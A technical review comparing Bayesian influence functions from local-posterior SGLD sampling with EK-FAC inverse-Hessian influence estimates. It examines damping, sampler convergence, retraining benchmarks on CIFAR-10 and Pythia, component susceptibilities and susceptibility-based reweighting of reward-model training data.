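| Run | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 | Curvature 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
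| Inception-v1 image classifier, ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-14M language model, retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Pythia models, scaling comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-2.8B, text from the Pile | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Damping of 0.001, for comparison | – | – | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

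In the CIFAR-10 run, a direction's weight falls by a tenth only when its curvature reaches about 5.6. The threshold is about 6.9 for the language-model retraining and 0.39 for Pythia-2.8B. All flatter directions count almost equally, as they would in a plain dot product of gradients. The ASTRA experiments described earlier sorted directions by eigenvalues between 0.1 and 0.00001. At a ratio of 50, the weights of two such directions would differ by at most 0.2%.

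The earlier rule was that a damping of δ resembles further training for a time 1/δ, so a ratio of 50 corresponds to a time of 0.02, or two steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, Kreer and colleagues set the damping for EK-FAC to 10⁻⁸. To leading order, then, the two methods predicted the results of very different amounts of training.

### Do the higher-order terms rescue it?

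The leading term alone can't be sufficient for a network the size of the ResNet-9, which has 1,972,792 parameters. With γ = 10,000, each weight typically moves by 0.01, but the whole parameter vector moves a distance of about 14. Over that distance, the curvature of individual losses may matter a great deal.

The next term in the expansion of the covariance is half the trace of H_φM⁻¹HᵢM⁻¹, where M = βH + γI and H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of the observable and the example's loss. If the pull dominates M, this term becomes as large as the leading one once

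tr(H_φHᵢ) = 2γ · (∇φ·∇ℓᵢ).

With γ = 10,000 and a gradient product of 1, the trace must reach 20,000. A single direction in which both losses have curvature of about 141 would be enough, as would many directions with smaller curvatures. The higher-order terms may therefore be substantial even at the published settings.

It is less clear whether they improve the prediction. In the three-point regression, the trace term made the covariance 21% too large as a prediction for retraining, because the term measures how the posterior narrows. At the centre of Model A, where both weights are zero, the same term gives the correct response of c = ab, while every damped formula gives zero.

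We now repeat that second case, the clearest advantage we found for the covariance, with realistic settings. If the average squared input is 1, the size of the response depends on nβ/γ². With nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000, the covariance estimate is 0.000002 times the correct value. On an ordinary stretch of the valley, where a² + b² = 1, it is 0.02 times the correct value.

So the covariance detects an effect that damping misses, but gives it about 10,000 times less weight than an ordinary one. Recovering two thirds of the correct response at the centre would require nβ to be about 100γ², which is 10¹⁰ for this γ.

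A quartic minimum such as Model B's is just as hard to detect. If the average loss rises as qw⁴ along some direction, this barely affects samples with a spread of 0.01 unless q is in the hundreds of thousands. For smaller q, the pull sets the posterior's width along that direction, and the response is about the same as along an exactly flat direction.

### What it means to state the distribution

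The meaning of the estimate is clear because γ is part of the stated distribution. But two values of γ define two posteriors with different covariances. A better sampler would estimate each covariance more accurately, but it wouldn't show which one predicts the results of retraining. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a rigorous account of how to choose β and γ.

The pull also depends on coordinates in the same way damping does. In Model A, the weights (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.01) give the same function. With the CIFAR-10 settings and an average squared input of 1, the local posterior estimates the response of c as 0.0004rᵢxᵢ at the first point and 0.0196rᵢxᵢ at the second, where rᵢ is the residual. The second estimate is 49 times the first, but the correct response for the average loss is rᵢxᵢ at both points.

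Kreer and colleagues suggest treating β and γ as tools for studying influence at different scales, which seems reasonable for exploring a model. A training image of a lemon could help with a query image of an orange at a coarse scale, because both show fruit, and hurt at a finer scale, because the fruits are different. To predict what happens when somebody retrains the network, though, we need a reason to prefer one scale.

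On CIFAR-10, they varied nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, so γ/(nβ) ranged from 0.33 to 1,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) stayed stable as long as the recorded losses had settled. This suggests that the precise treatment of moderate curvatures had little effect on the ranking in that test. In the language-model retraining test, however, the score depended strongly on the settings.

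### How far the chains get

Even with well-chosen β and γ, a short chain may not reach the local posterior. Along a direction with no curvature, each SGLD step multiplies the displacement from ŵ by 1 − εγ/2 and adds noise. The chain's correlation with its earlier positions therefore decays over about 2/(εγ) steps, its relaxation time. Curvature in the loss shortens this time, so the chain relaxes most slowly along flat directions.

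The following relaxation times are our own arithmetic for the plain update, using the published step sizes:

| Run | Step size ε | Relaxation time, steps | Draws per chain | Burn-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.0001 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 retraining | 0.00001 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Language-model retraining | 0.000002 | 20 | 300 | 150 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.0000008 | 357 | 1,000 | 100 |
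| Scaling comparison | 0.000005 | 1,333 | 500 | 0 |

In the scaling comparison, the chains stop well before one relaxation time. By the last step, the variance along a flat direction has reached 53% of its value under the local posterior, and its average over the run is about 30%. A smaller variance has the same effect on the leading term as a stronger pull, so the effective damping in flat directions is about 34 instead of the nominal 10. Stopping the LiSSA solver early adds damping to an inverse-Hessian estimate in much the same way.

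The CIFAR-10 chains are long enough to spread out but still contain few independent draws. Successive positions along a flat direction have a correlation of 0.95, so the 400 pooled draws estimate a covariance only about as well as 20 independent ones would. Two uncorrelated losses that vary only along such directions would typically show a sample correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative. Errors this large matter for a single pair of examples, but they can partly cancel when the LDS sums thousands of scores.

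Starting the chain at ŵ without a burn-in also adds positive covariance between the losses on examples that may otherwise be largely unrelated. The trained parameters have an unusually low loss, so the losses on many examples rise together as the chain spreads out.

These calculations don't carry over directly to preconditioned samplers, which give each weight its own step size. RMSProp-SGLD, for example, takes larger steps for weights whose recent gradients have been small. If the sampler rescales the pull and the noise consistently, its target distribution stays nearly the same, and the ratio γ/(nβ) keeps its meaning. But the relaxation time differs from weight to weight and can be much shorter. Kreer and colleagues report that preconditioned samplers gave better results over a wider range of settings.

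### What the consistency theorem guarantees

The local posterior depends on a particular dataset. The consistency theorem in *Linear Response Estimators* gives conditions under which the posterior's covariances also provide information about the population the data came from.

Let q be the true data distribution, and let ξ describe a small change to it that makes some kinds of data more common and others less so. Write ΔK for the resulting change in the population loss and ΔKₙ for its estimate from n examples. If φₙ is the corresponding estimate of the observable φ, then

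Cov_data(φₙ, ΔKₙ) − Cov_population(φ, ΔK) → 0 in probability

as nβ → ∞ and β → 0. The first covariance uses a posterior built from the n examples, and the second uses one built from the population loss. Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n satisfies both conditions.

As nβ grows, both posteriors concentrate near the minima, where resolution of singularities describes the loss. Shrinking β suppresses the random differences between the dataset loss and the population loss, because those differences enter the proof multiplied by √β.

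The assumption of an analytic model excludes ReLU networks. Elliott and Murfet also require ξ and the log-probabilities to have finite fourth moments, and near the minima, the variability of the observable between examples must shrink at least as fast as its average. A related result in the same paper covers individual pairs of examples, the case that matters for the BIF. Under somewhat stronger moment conditions, the bias of the estimate also tends to zero.

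The theorem covers a Gaussian pull of fixed strength γ, since that is one possible prior. With γ fixed, γ/(nβ) tends to zero as nβ grows. But in the published runs this ratio is between 3.5 and 100, so the pull affects the samples far more than it would in the limit.

The theorem is also less important for data attribution than for conclusions about the population, such as which kinds of text affect a model's loss. The derivative with respect to an example's weight in the actual dataset already equals a covariance under that dataset's posterior, with no limit required. The theorem doesn't establish whether retraining follows the posterior.

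The restriction to exact posterior averages matters most. Elliott and Murfet list finite step size, finite chain length and correlation between successive draws as a further layer of approximation that they don't analyse. They cite Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, who show that SGLD with a constant step size stays biased however long the chain runs.

### Samplers tested against known answers

The existing guarantees for SGLD don't fill this gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) review them in *From Global to Local* and find that they generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together, violate this assumption. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N exceeds 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that Langevin sampling with full gradients diverges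 in such cases.

In Model B, for the density exp(−w⁴) and a step size of 0.01, an update without noise multiplies w by 1 − 0.02w². From w = 11, the next positions are about −15.6, 61 and −4,400. A Gaussian pull can't prevent this divergence, because its force grows only linearly in w while the slope of w⁴ grows as w³.

But a chain that starts at zero would have to reach about 10 before it explodes, and the density there is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times its value at zero, so in practice it would never get that far. A sampler can therefore fail in the long-run sense of the theorems and still be accurate near the minimum over any run of practical length. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining this local success as an open problem.

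In the meantime, they test samplers on deep linear networks whose local learning coefficients are known exactly. They start a chain at an optimal parameter setting, estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss, and compare it with the true value. At the most degenerate minima, the networks have about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The limit is only about 10,000 parameters at less degenerate minima, because calculating the true value for larger networks takes too much computation.

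The comparison covers plain SGLD, two versions with adaptive step sizes (based on RMSProp and Adam), and two samplers that use momentum. Each sampler gave the right coefficient on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. The two adaptive versions worked over a wider range of step sizes, varied less, and more often ranked networks correctly by degeneracy.

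Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, the estimates become absurd and the recorded losses show large spikes, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually. They saw a similar advantage over plain SGLD in a small attention-only transformer, where SGLD could produce plausible estimates that gave no sign of trouble. No exact coefficient exists for the transformer, so they based this comparison on how stable and consistent the estimates were.

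The reliability of all three Langevin samplers depended on how degenerate the minimum was. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive versions overestimated it at the less degenerate minima, though with less variance. If degeneracy changes between two checkpoints, part of the difference in their estimates could therefore be sampler error.

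The benchmark supports using SGLD-type samplers, particularly RMSProp-SGLD, near a trained network, but it tests only the average loss. An influence estimate needs the covariances between individual losses, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose a loss has two quadratic directions, and a sampler produces 50% too much variance in one and 50% too little in the other. The directions then contribute 0.75 and 0.25 to the learning coefficient instead of 0.5 each, so the total is still 1. But influences that act through the first direction come out 50% too large, and those that act through the second 50% too small. Models small enough to integrate numerically, such as Model A, could be used to test the covariances directly.

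## Covariance and inverse-Hessian estimates compared, 2025 to 2026

If posterior covariances handle degenerate directions better than inverse curvature does, they should predict retraining more accurately in networks where such directions matter. Kreer and colleagues compared the two approaches on an image classifier and a small language model. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) did about as well as EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer curvature approximation, on the classifier and clearly worse on the language model. Neither experiment varied how degenerate the network was, so the scores measure overall performance, not how well each method handles degenerate directions.

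### Retraining an image classifier

The classifier was a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Kreer and colleagues chose an "attribution set" of training images whose influence they wanted to estimate, and varied its size. They trained 100 new networks on random subsets of this set and recorded each network's loss on each of the 10,000 test images. They then repeated the whole procedure with five seeds.

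The BIF and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores (LDS) throughout. The BIF scored slightly higher on small attribution sets. EK-FAC scored slightly higher on large ones, but that gap was within the margin of error. Both did better than gradient similarity (the plain dot product of two loss gradients) and TRAK, although TRAK ran on a single network here and normally averages over several. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

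The scores varied substantially between seeds, but the methods' scores mostly rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss much of the effect of training examples. Noise in the retrained networks probably contributes, because each subset got only one training run. We calculated earlier that this noise can keep even a perfect method's score far below 1. Since the scores move together, comparing the methods within each seed would be more sensitive than comparing separate error bars.

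The formula in their appendix also departs from the usual LDS, which correlates predictions with outcomes across the subsets for one test example at a time. The printed formula correlates them across the test examples, separately for each subset. Suppose one test image has a loss near 2 in every retrained network and another has a loss near 0.1. A method that always predicts a higher loss for the first image would rank the two correctly for every subset, without any information about the training data. The mistake may be in the notation rather than the code, but the meaning of the scores depends on which formula the code uses.

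### Eight epochs against one

The network used for the influence estimates had trained for eight epochs, but the retrained networks trained for only one. The batch size was 1,024. When the attribution set was a tenth of the 47,500 available images and each subset held a tenth of that set, a subset had only 475 images, so the epoch was a single gradient step after a short warm-up phase on other images. With the full attribution set and half of its images in each subset, an epoch was about 23 steps.

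The difference in damping could explain the BIF's lead on small sets. By the rule above, a damping of δ resembles training for a time 1/δ. At the listed learning rate of 10, one step corresponds to a damping of 0.1 on the average loss, and 23 steps to about 0.004. The BIF's settings imply a damping of 50, and Kreer and colleagues set EK-FAC's to 10⁻⁸. For a single step, the BIF's damping is therefore too large by a factor of 500, and EK-FAC's is too small by a factor of ten million. Longer runs correspond to smaller damping, which fits EK-FAC's better results on large sets.

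The calculation is rough because the rule assumes constant curvature and ignores momentum. But running EK-FAC with a damping of 50 would test the explanation, since its leading term would then be approximately the same as the BIF's. The published sweep varies the sampler's settings but not EK-FAC's damping.

Kreer and colleagues suggest that the BIF's lead on small sets may come from its sensitivity to higher-order geometry, but they can't rule out that it comes from errors in EK-FAC's approximation or "some other more mundane difference between the techniques".

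The BIF's advantage over gradient similarity is more informative, because at a damping of 50 its leading term is nearly a gradient dot product except along steep directions. The BIF predicted retraining better than the dot product did, so either the steep directions or the higher-order terms must have improved its predictions.

### Fine-tuning a language model

For the language-model test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, on English Wikipedia. The training set had 4,096 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the evaluation set had 256. They fine-tuned 100 models, each on a random half of the training set.

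| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's score is the best from a wide search over sampler settings, so a poor choice among those settings can't explain the gap. A correlation computed from 100 subsets has a sampling error of about 0.1 even when nothing else varies, which may help explain why the standard deviations look large. If the standard deviations describe the spread across evaluation sequences, the uncertainty in the averages is smaller than that spread, though the errors don't average out completely because all the sequences share the same 100 models.

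Using curvature improved the score only from 0.198 to 0.221. This isn't surprising, because each fine-tuning run used half of the training set, or 2,048 sequences, which is only eight steps at a batch size of 256. In eight steps, curvature reverses little of the change that an example's gradient causes. The test therefore provides little evidence about inverse curvature in any direction, degenerate or not.

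But if a gradient dot product is nearly sufficient, the BIF should have done well too, because its implied damping of 62.5 makes the leading term close to a dot product. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to current sampling practice and expect better samplers and settings to close it. We see three more specific possible explanations.

One is that the sampler moved only the attention weights, whereas fine-tuning changed all the parameters.

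The samples may also spread too far from the trained network. With γ = 50,000, a weight typically moves by about 0.0045 along flat directions. Eight AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 move a weight by roughly 0.00024 at most, so sampling moves each weight almost 20 times further than fine-tuning does. The higher-order terms then reflect the loss at distances fine-tuning never reaches.

Finally, the covariance estimate may be too noisy. By the same calculation as for the CIFAR-10 chains, the 1,200 pooled draws are equivalent to about 60 independent ones, so each estimated correlation has an error of about 0.13. Many pairs of sequences could have true correlations smaller than this.

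### How much does the posterior matter?

We can separate some of these explanations by replacing the posterior samples with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. Let w = ŵ + z/√γ, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the losses are nearly linear over this distance, their covariance is

Cov(φ, ℓᵢ) ≈ (1/γ) · ∇φ·∇ℓᵢ.

This is gradient similarity up to a constant. With a finite number of draws, it is a noisy estimate of gradient similarity from a limited number of random directions. If the losses curve noticeably, there is also a second-order term, (1/2γ²) · tr(H_φHᵢ), where H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of the two losses.

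The local posterior differs from this noise only because the training loss restricts the samples. As we calculated earlier, the loss barely restricts them along degenerate directions at the CIFAR-10 settings, unless it rises extremely fast.

If the posterior predicts retraining better than noise at these settings, the improvement has to come mainly from steeper directions, where inverse curvature is also available. Kreer and colleagues compare the BIF with gradient similarity but not with noise of matching size. A control using such noise would keep the second-order term and the sampling error, so it would show how much the posterior itself contributes.

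### Computing cost

The BIF's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 prompt-completion pairs, using Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and four A100 GPUs. For the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC also stored 41 GiB of fitted matrices on disk for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

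Most of EK-FAC's computation goes into the initial fit, for which Kreer and colleagues used a million texts. The fit is reusable, so the average computation per query falls as the number of queries grows. The BIF has no initial fit, but it must run every training sequence and query through the network at each of 2,000 draws, which is 836,000 forward passes by our count. The two methods process similar numbers of texts, so the number of texts can't explain a hundredfold difference by itself. Other factors must contribute, such as decomposing large matrices and the memory-saving options that moved part of EK-FAC's work to the CPU.

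Theoretical time complexity is also a poor guide to running time. In the paper, EK-FAC's complexity is proportional to the number of training examples times the number of queries, and the BIF's is proportional to the number of draws times the sum of training examples and queries. With 47,500 training images, 10,000 queries and 400 draws, EK-FAC's scoring should take about 20 times as much computation as the BIF's. In practice, EK-FAC was five times faster on CIFAR-10. The formula for EK-FAC includes recalculating the training gradients for every query, which an efficient implementation can avoid.

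The BIF can also measure influence between single tokens, whereas EK-FAC's usual per-token score measures how one training token affects the whole query. A language model already calculates a separate loss for every token, so the same draws give the covariance between every training token and every query token. On Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations included "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

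These results establish speed and plausibility but not accuracy, because Kreer and colleagues lacked the compute to retrain at this scale. We calculated earlier that the chains in the compute comparison stop before they have spread out fully along flat directions, and longer chains would take more compute. Neither method gave readily interpretable results for complete passages on Pythia-2.8B. The top three training sequences under the BIF mostly shared common tokens with the query.

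### When the methods disagree about the sign

Kreer and colleagues also compared the most influential ImageNet images for Inception-v1, an older image classifier. For three of the four queries they show, the BIF and EK-FAC agreed on the single most influential training image. The two methods sometimes disagreed about whether an image helps or hurts. When the query was a lemon, oranges were helpful under the BIF and harmful under EK-FAC. A similar reversal occurred for a sea bird.

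They attribute the difference to the two methods measuring influence at different scales. We think the second-order term may be enough to explain the difference. Random changes to the weights can damage features that the network uses for all fruit, so the losses on lemons and oranges rise together. The resulting positive covariance counts as helpful influence, even if upweighting oranges would push the network's predictions away from "lemon".

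This would also explain why the BIF's most harmful images typically had scores ten times smaller than its most helpful ones, while EK-FAC's most harmful and most helpful images often had scores of similar size. As we saw earlier, the second-order term can only make two losses without negative curvature look more helpful to each other, and retraining has no such effect. EK-FAC could therefore be right about how the oranges affect retraining while the BIF is right about how they affect the posterior average. Retraining the classifier with fewer oranges would settle the question for this query.

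### Influence during training

The BIF doesn't require a minimum, so we can calculate it at any point in training. Lee and colleagues use this to study how influence changes as a network learns. Their theory treats a sudden change in what the network has learned as a phase transition, in which the posterior divides its probability between two regions U and V. The covariance between two losses then has two parts: the average covariance within each region, and a part due to the difference between the regions,

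π_U π_V (μᵢ,U − μᵢ,V)(μⱼ,U − μⱼ,V).

Here π_U and π_V are the probabilities of the regions, and μᵢ,U is the average loss on example i in region U. The product π_Uπ_V is largest when both probabilities are one half, so influence should peak in the middle of a transition. It may also change sign.

They tested this on the two-layer linear network described earlier, which learns the features of eight objects. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. During the first stage, giving the dog more weight helps the network learn about the sparrow. Later, when the network has to tell mammals from birds, the extra weight hinders learning about the sparrow. Both the BIF and retraining without the dog showed these changes.

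In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training. The effect on the cat was largest around epoch 6,000, when the dog's measured influence on the cat also peaked. The effect on the sparrow was largest earlier. This supports the claim that one influence score for a whole training run can hide important changes.

It provides less support for the explanation based on two posterior regions. The sampler starts from one checkpoint and the pull keeps it nearby, so it is unlikely to visit both regions. The peak could also have a simpler cause. If removing the dog delays the fall in the cat's loss by 50 epochs, then at any moment the cat's loss differs between the two training runs by about 50 times the slope of the loss curve. This difference peaks when the loss is falling fastest.

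The analytical calculation by Lee and colleagues, whose results resembled those from retraining, differentiates the network's path through training with respect to the weight on the dog, much as unrolled differentiation does. It needs neither a posterior nor an inverse Hessian.

This network is highly degenerate. It has 50 hidden units and, by our count, 1,150 parameters, but only 120 independent input–output weights, so 1,030 of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero at a perfect fit. Moving along the corresponding directions doesn't change the predictions, so they are harmless and a pseudo-inverse can handle them. Lee and colleagues found the same trend with a damped Hessian and a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. The experiment therefore shows that covariances can work in a degenerate network, but not that they are necessary.

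The choice of settings also weakens the test. The BIF curves in the main comparison use the settings that correlated best with retraining in a large sweep. The best results generally came from a strong pull and small steps, and β mattered less. A strong pull keeps the samples close to the trained parameters, which reduces the contribution of the higher-order geometry that motivates the method.

The language-model results have no such ground truth, but they agree with other evidence about when one skill develops. In Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues measured the influence between tokens that complete a repeated pattern. Predicting such tokens depends on an "induction circuit", a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The influence between these tokens started to change after 128 training steps and peaked at about 30,000. Earlier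 research found that the circuit begins to form and peaks at about those times.

They also trained their own Pythia-14M, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The influence between repeated tokens jumped shortly after the attention heads began to show induction behaviour. Upweighting repeated patterns when the circuit began to form sped up its development significantly more than upweighting them earlier. This is a useful causal test of timing, but the attention heads' behaviour also marks the right moment, so the result doesn't depend on measuring influence with a covariance.

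### Susceptibilities of model components

A susceptibility measures how a posterior average responds to a small change in the data distribution. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies susceptibilities to parts of a network instead of its predictions. For an attention head, the observable is the increase in the overall loss when the head's weights vary and all other weights keep their trained values. The covariance of this increase with the loss on a single token measures how the head responds when that token becomes more common.

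At a minimum of the overall loss, its gradient is zero, so the gradient of this observable is zero too. Every damped influence function then gives zero, and the response comes entirely from higher-order terms. Susceptibilities of components are therefore a case in which the covariance contains information that the classical formula lacks. But ordinary curvature can produce that information through the trace term, so a nonzero susceptibility doesn't require a singular Hessian.

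Baker and colleagues calculated these responses for a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the data. One component explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The smaller components helped them separate the heads of the induction circuit from those with other functions, in agreement with earlier studies of the same model.

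The heads therefore respond in largely the same way, and the differences between them account for a small part of the variation. Baker and colleagues checked whether the responses simply tracked each token's loss or the change in loss after removing a head, and found very small correlations with both. The same token could also have a positive or a negative response depending on its context.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text. Removing the shared component and grouping tokens with similar responses gave 510 clusters, such as exponents in mathematical expressions, opening brackets in function calls, and words like "thus" and "therefore". Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a separate interpretability method, had found in the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also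 stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

The match with sparse autoencoders is good evidence that the responses reflect something about language or the models, but doesn't show whether the posterior is needed to find it. Gaussian noise in a head's weights would also produce covariances between that head and individual tokens, and tokens that depend on similar features could still cluster together. Repeating the clustering with noise of the same size would show how many of the 510 clusters depend on sampling from the posterior.

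These studies also aren't independent evaluations of the covariance approach. Jesse Hoogland co-authored the BIF paper, the study of influence during training, and *Structural Inference*. Daniel Murfet co-authored the two studies of model components, as well as the reweighting experiments described below.

### Reweighting data and training again

The most practical test so far, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), uses susceptibilities to reweight a reward model's training data. A reward model scores a language model's answers and learns from pairs in which one answer was preferred. Such models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias with three groups of comparisons. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy group, the same style as the worse answer in the Normal group, and the less elaborate style in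 the Hard group.

The method takes four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original data and sample from the local posterior around it.
2. For each of the 74,508 training pairs, estimate how extra weight on the pair would change the average loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard groups. This gives a matrix χ with three rows and one column per pair.
3. Choose a target change t in the three losses. The main experiment used t = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard.
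4. Give pair j the weight 1 + α(χ⁺t)ⱼ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ and α sets the strength of the change. Then train a new reward model with these weights.

When a weight was negative, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's magnitude. This happened for 5.3% of the pairs in the main experiment. The table shows the average accuracy over five seeds for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, Google's open model with 9 billion parameters. The second target sets separate goals for five types of prompt, which makes 15 losses.

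| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2) with the simpler target. Accuracy on Easy fell by almost as much, so the model relied less on style without becoming more accurate overall. Reweighting by length alone did much worse, which suggests that the susceptibilities contained more information than answer length.

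As a side effect, the simpler target lowered Easy accuracy by 44.1 points on safe prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. They confirmed their suspicion by resetting the weights to 1 and retraining, which shrank the drop to 13.3 points and preserved the improvement on Hard.

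The linear formula predicts that the main experiment would change the three losses by about +2, −1 and −2. Wang and colleagues note that these changes are comparable in size to the losses themselves, so the linear approximation can't be accurate. They claim only that the covariances give a useful direction, and they treat α as a setting to tune. Even the direction was imperfect, because accuracy on Normal fell by 1.5 points when the target was a lower loss there.

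Wang and colleagues also use the same benchmark to define the target and to measure success. RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but they consulted it when choosing the target and α, so it isn't a fully independent test either.

Step 4 still requires inverting a matrix, though no longer the Hessian. The pseudo-inverse contains (χχᵀ)⁻¹, where χχᵀ is a 3 × 3 matrix for the simpler target. If two of the losses respond to the training pairs in nearly the same way, χχᵀ is close to singular, and small sampling errors in χ can cause large errors in the weights. Wang and colleagues cite Elliott and Murfet's remedy of damping this matrix, but they used the undamped version and did not investigate whether damping would change the results.

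The weights transferred well to other models in the same family. Without new susceptibility estimates, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating the original susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, so reusing the weights saves a lot of computation.

The main comparisons are with the length-based weights and with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model. SteerRM needs no retraining, and its best published gain on Hard is 13.2 points, though on a different model. Testing whether the covariances themselves matter would require filling χ with damped gradient products or EK-FAC estimates and leaving the other steps unchanged. Wang and colleagues cite a related method, Infusion, which uses EK-FAC estimates to edit training documents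 so that a retrained model behaves in a chosen way. Its effects also transfer between architectures.
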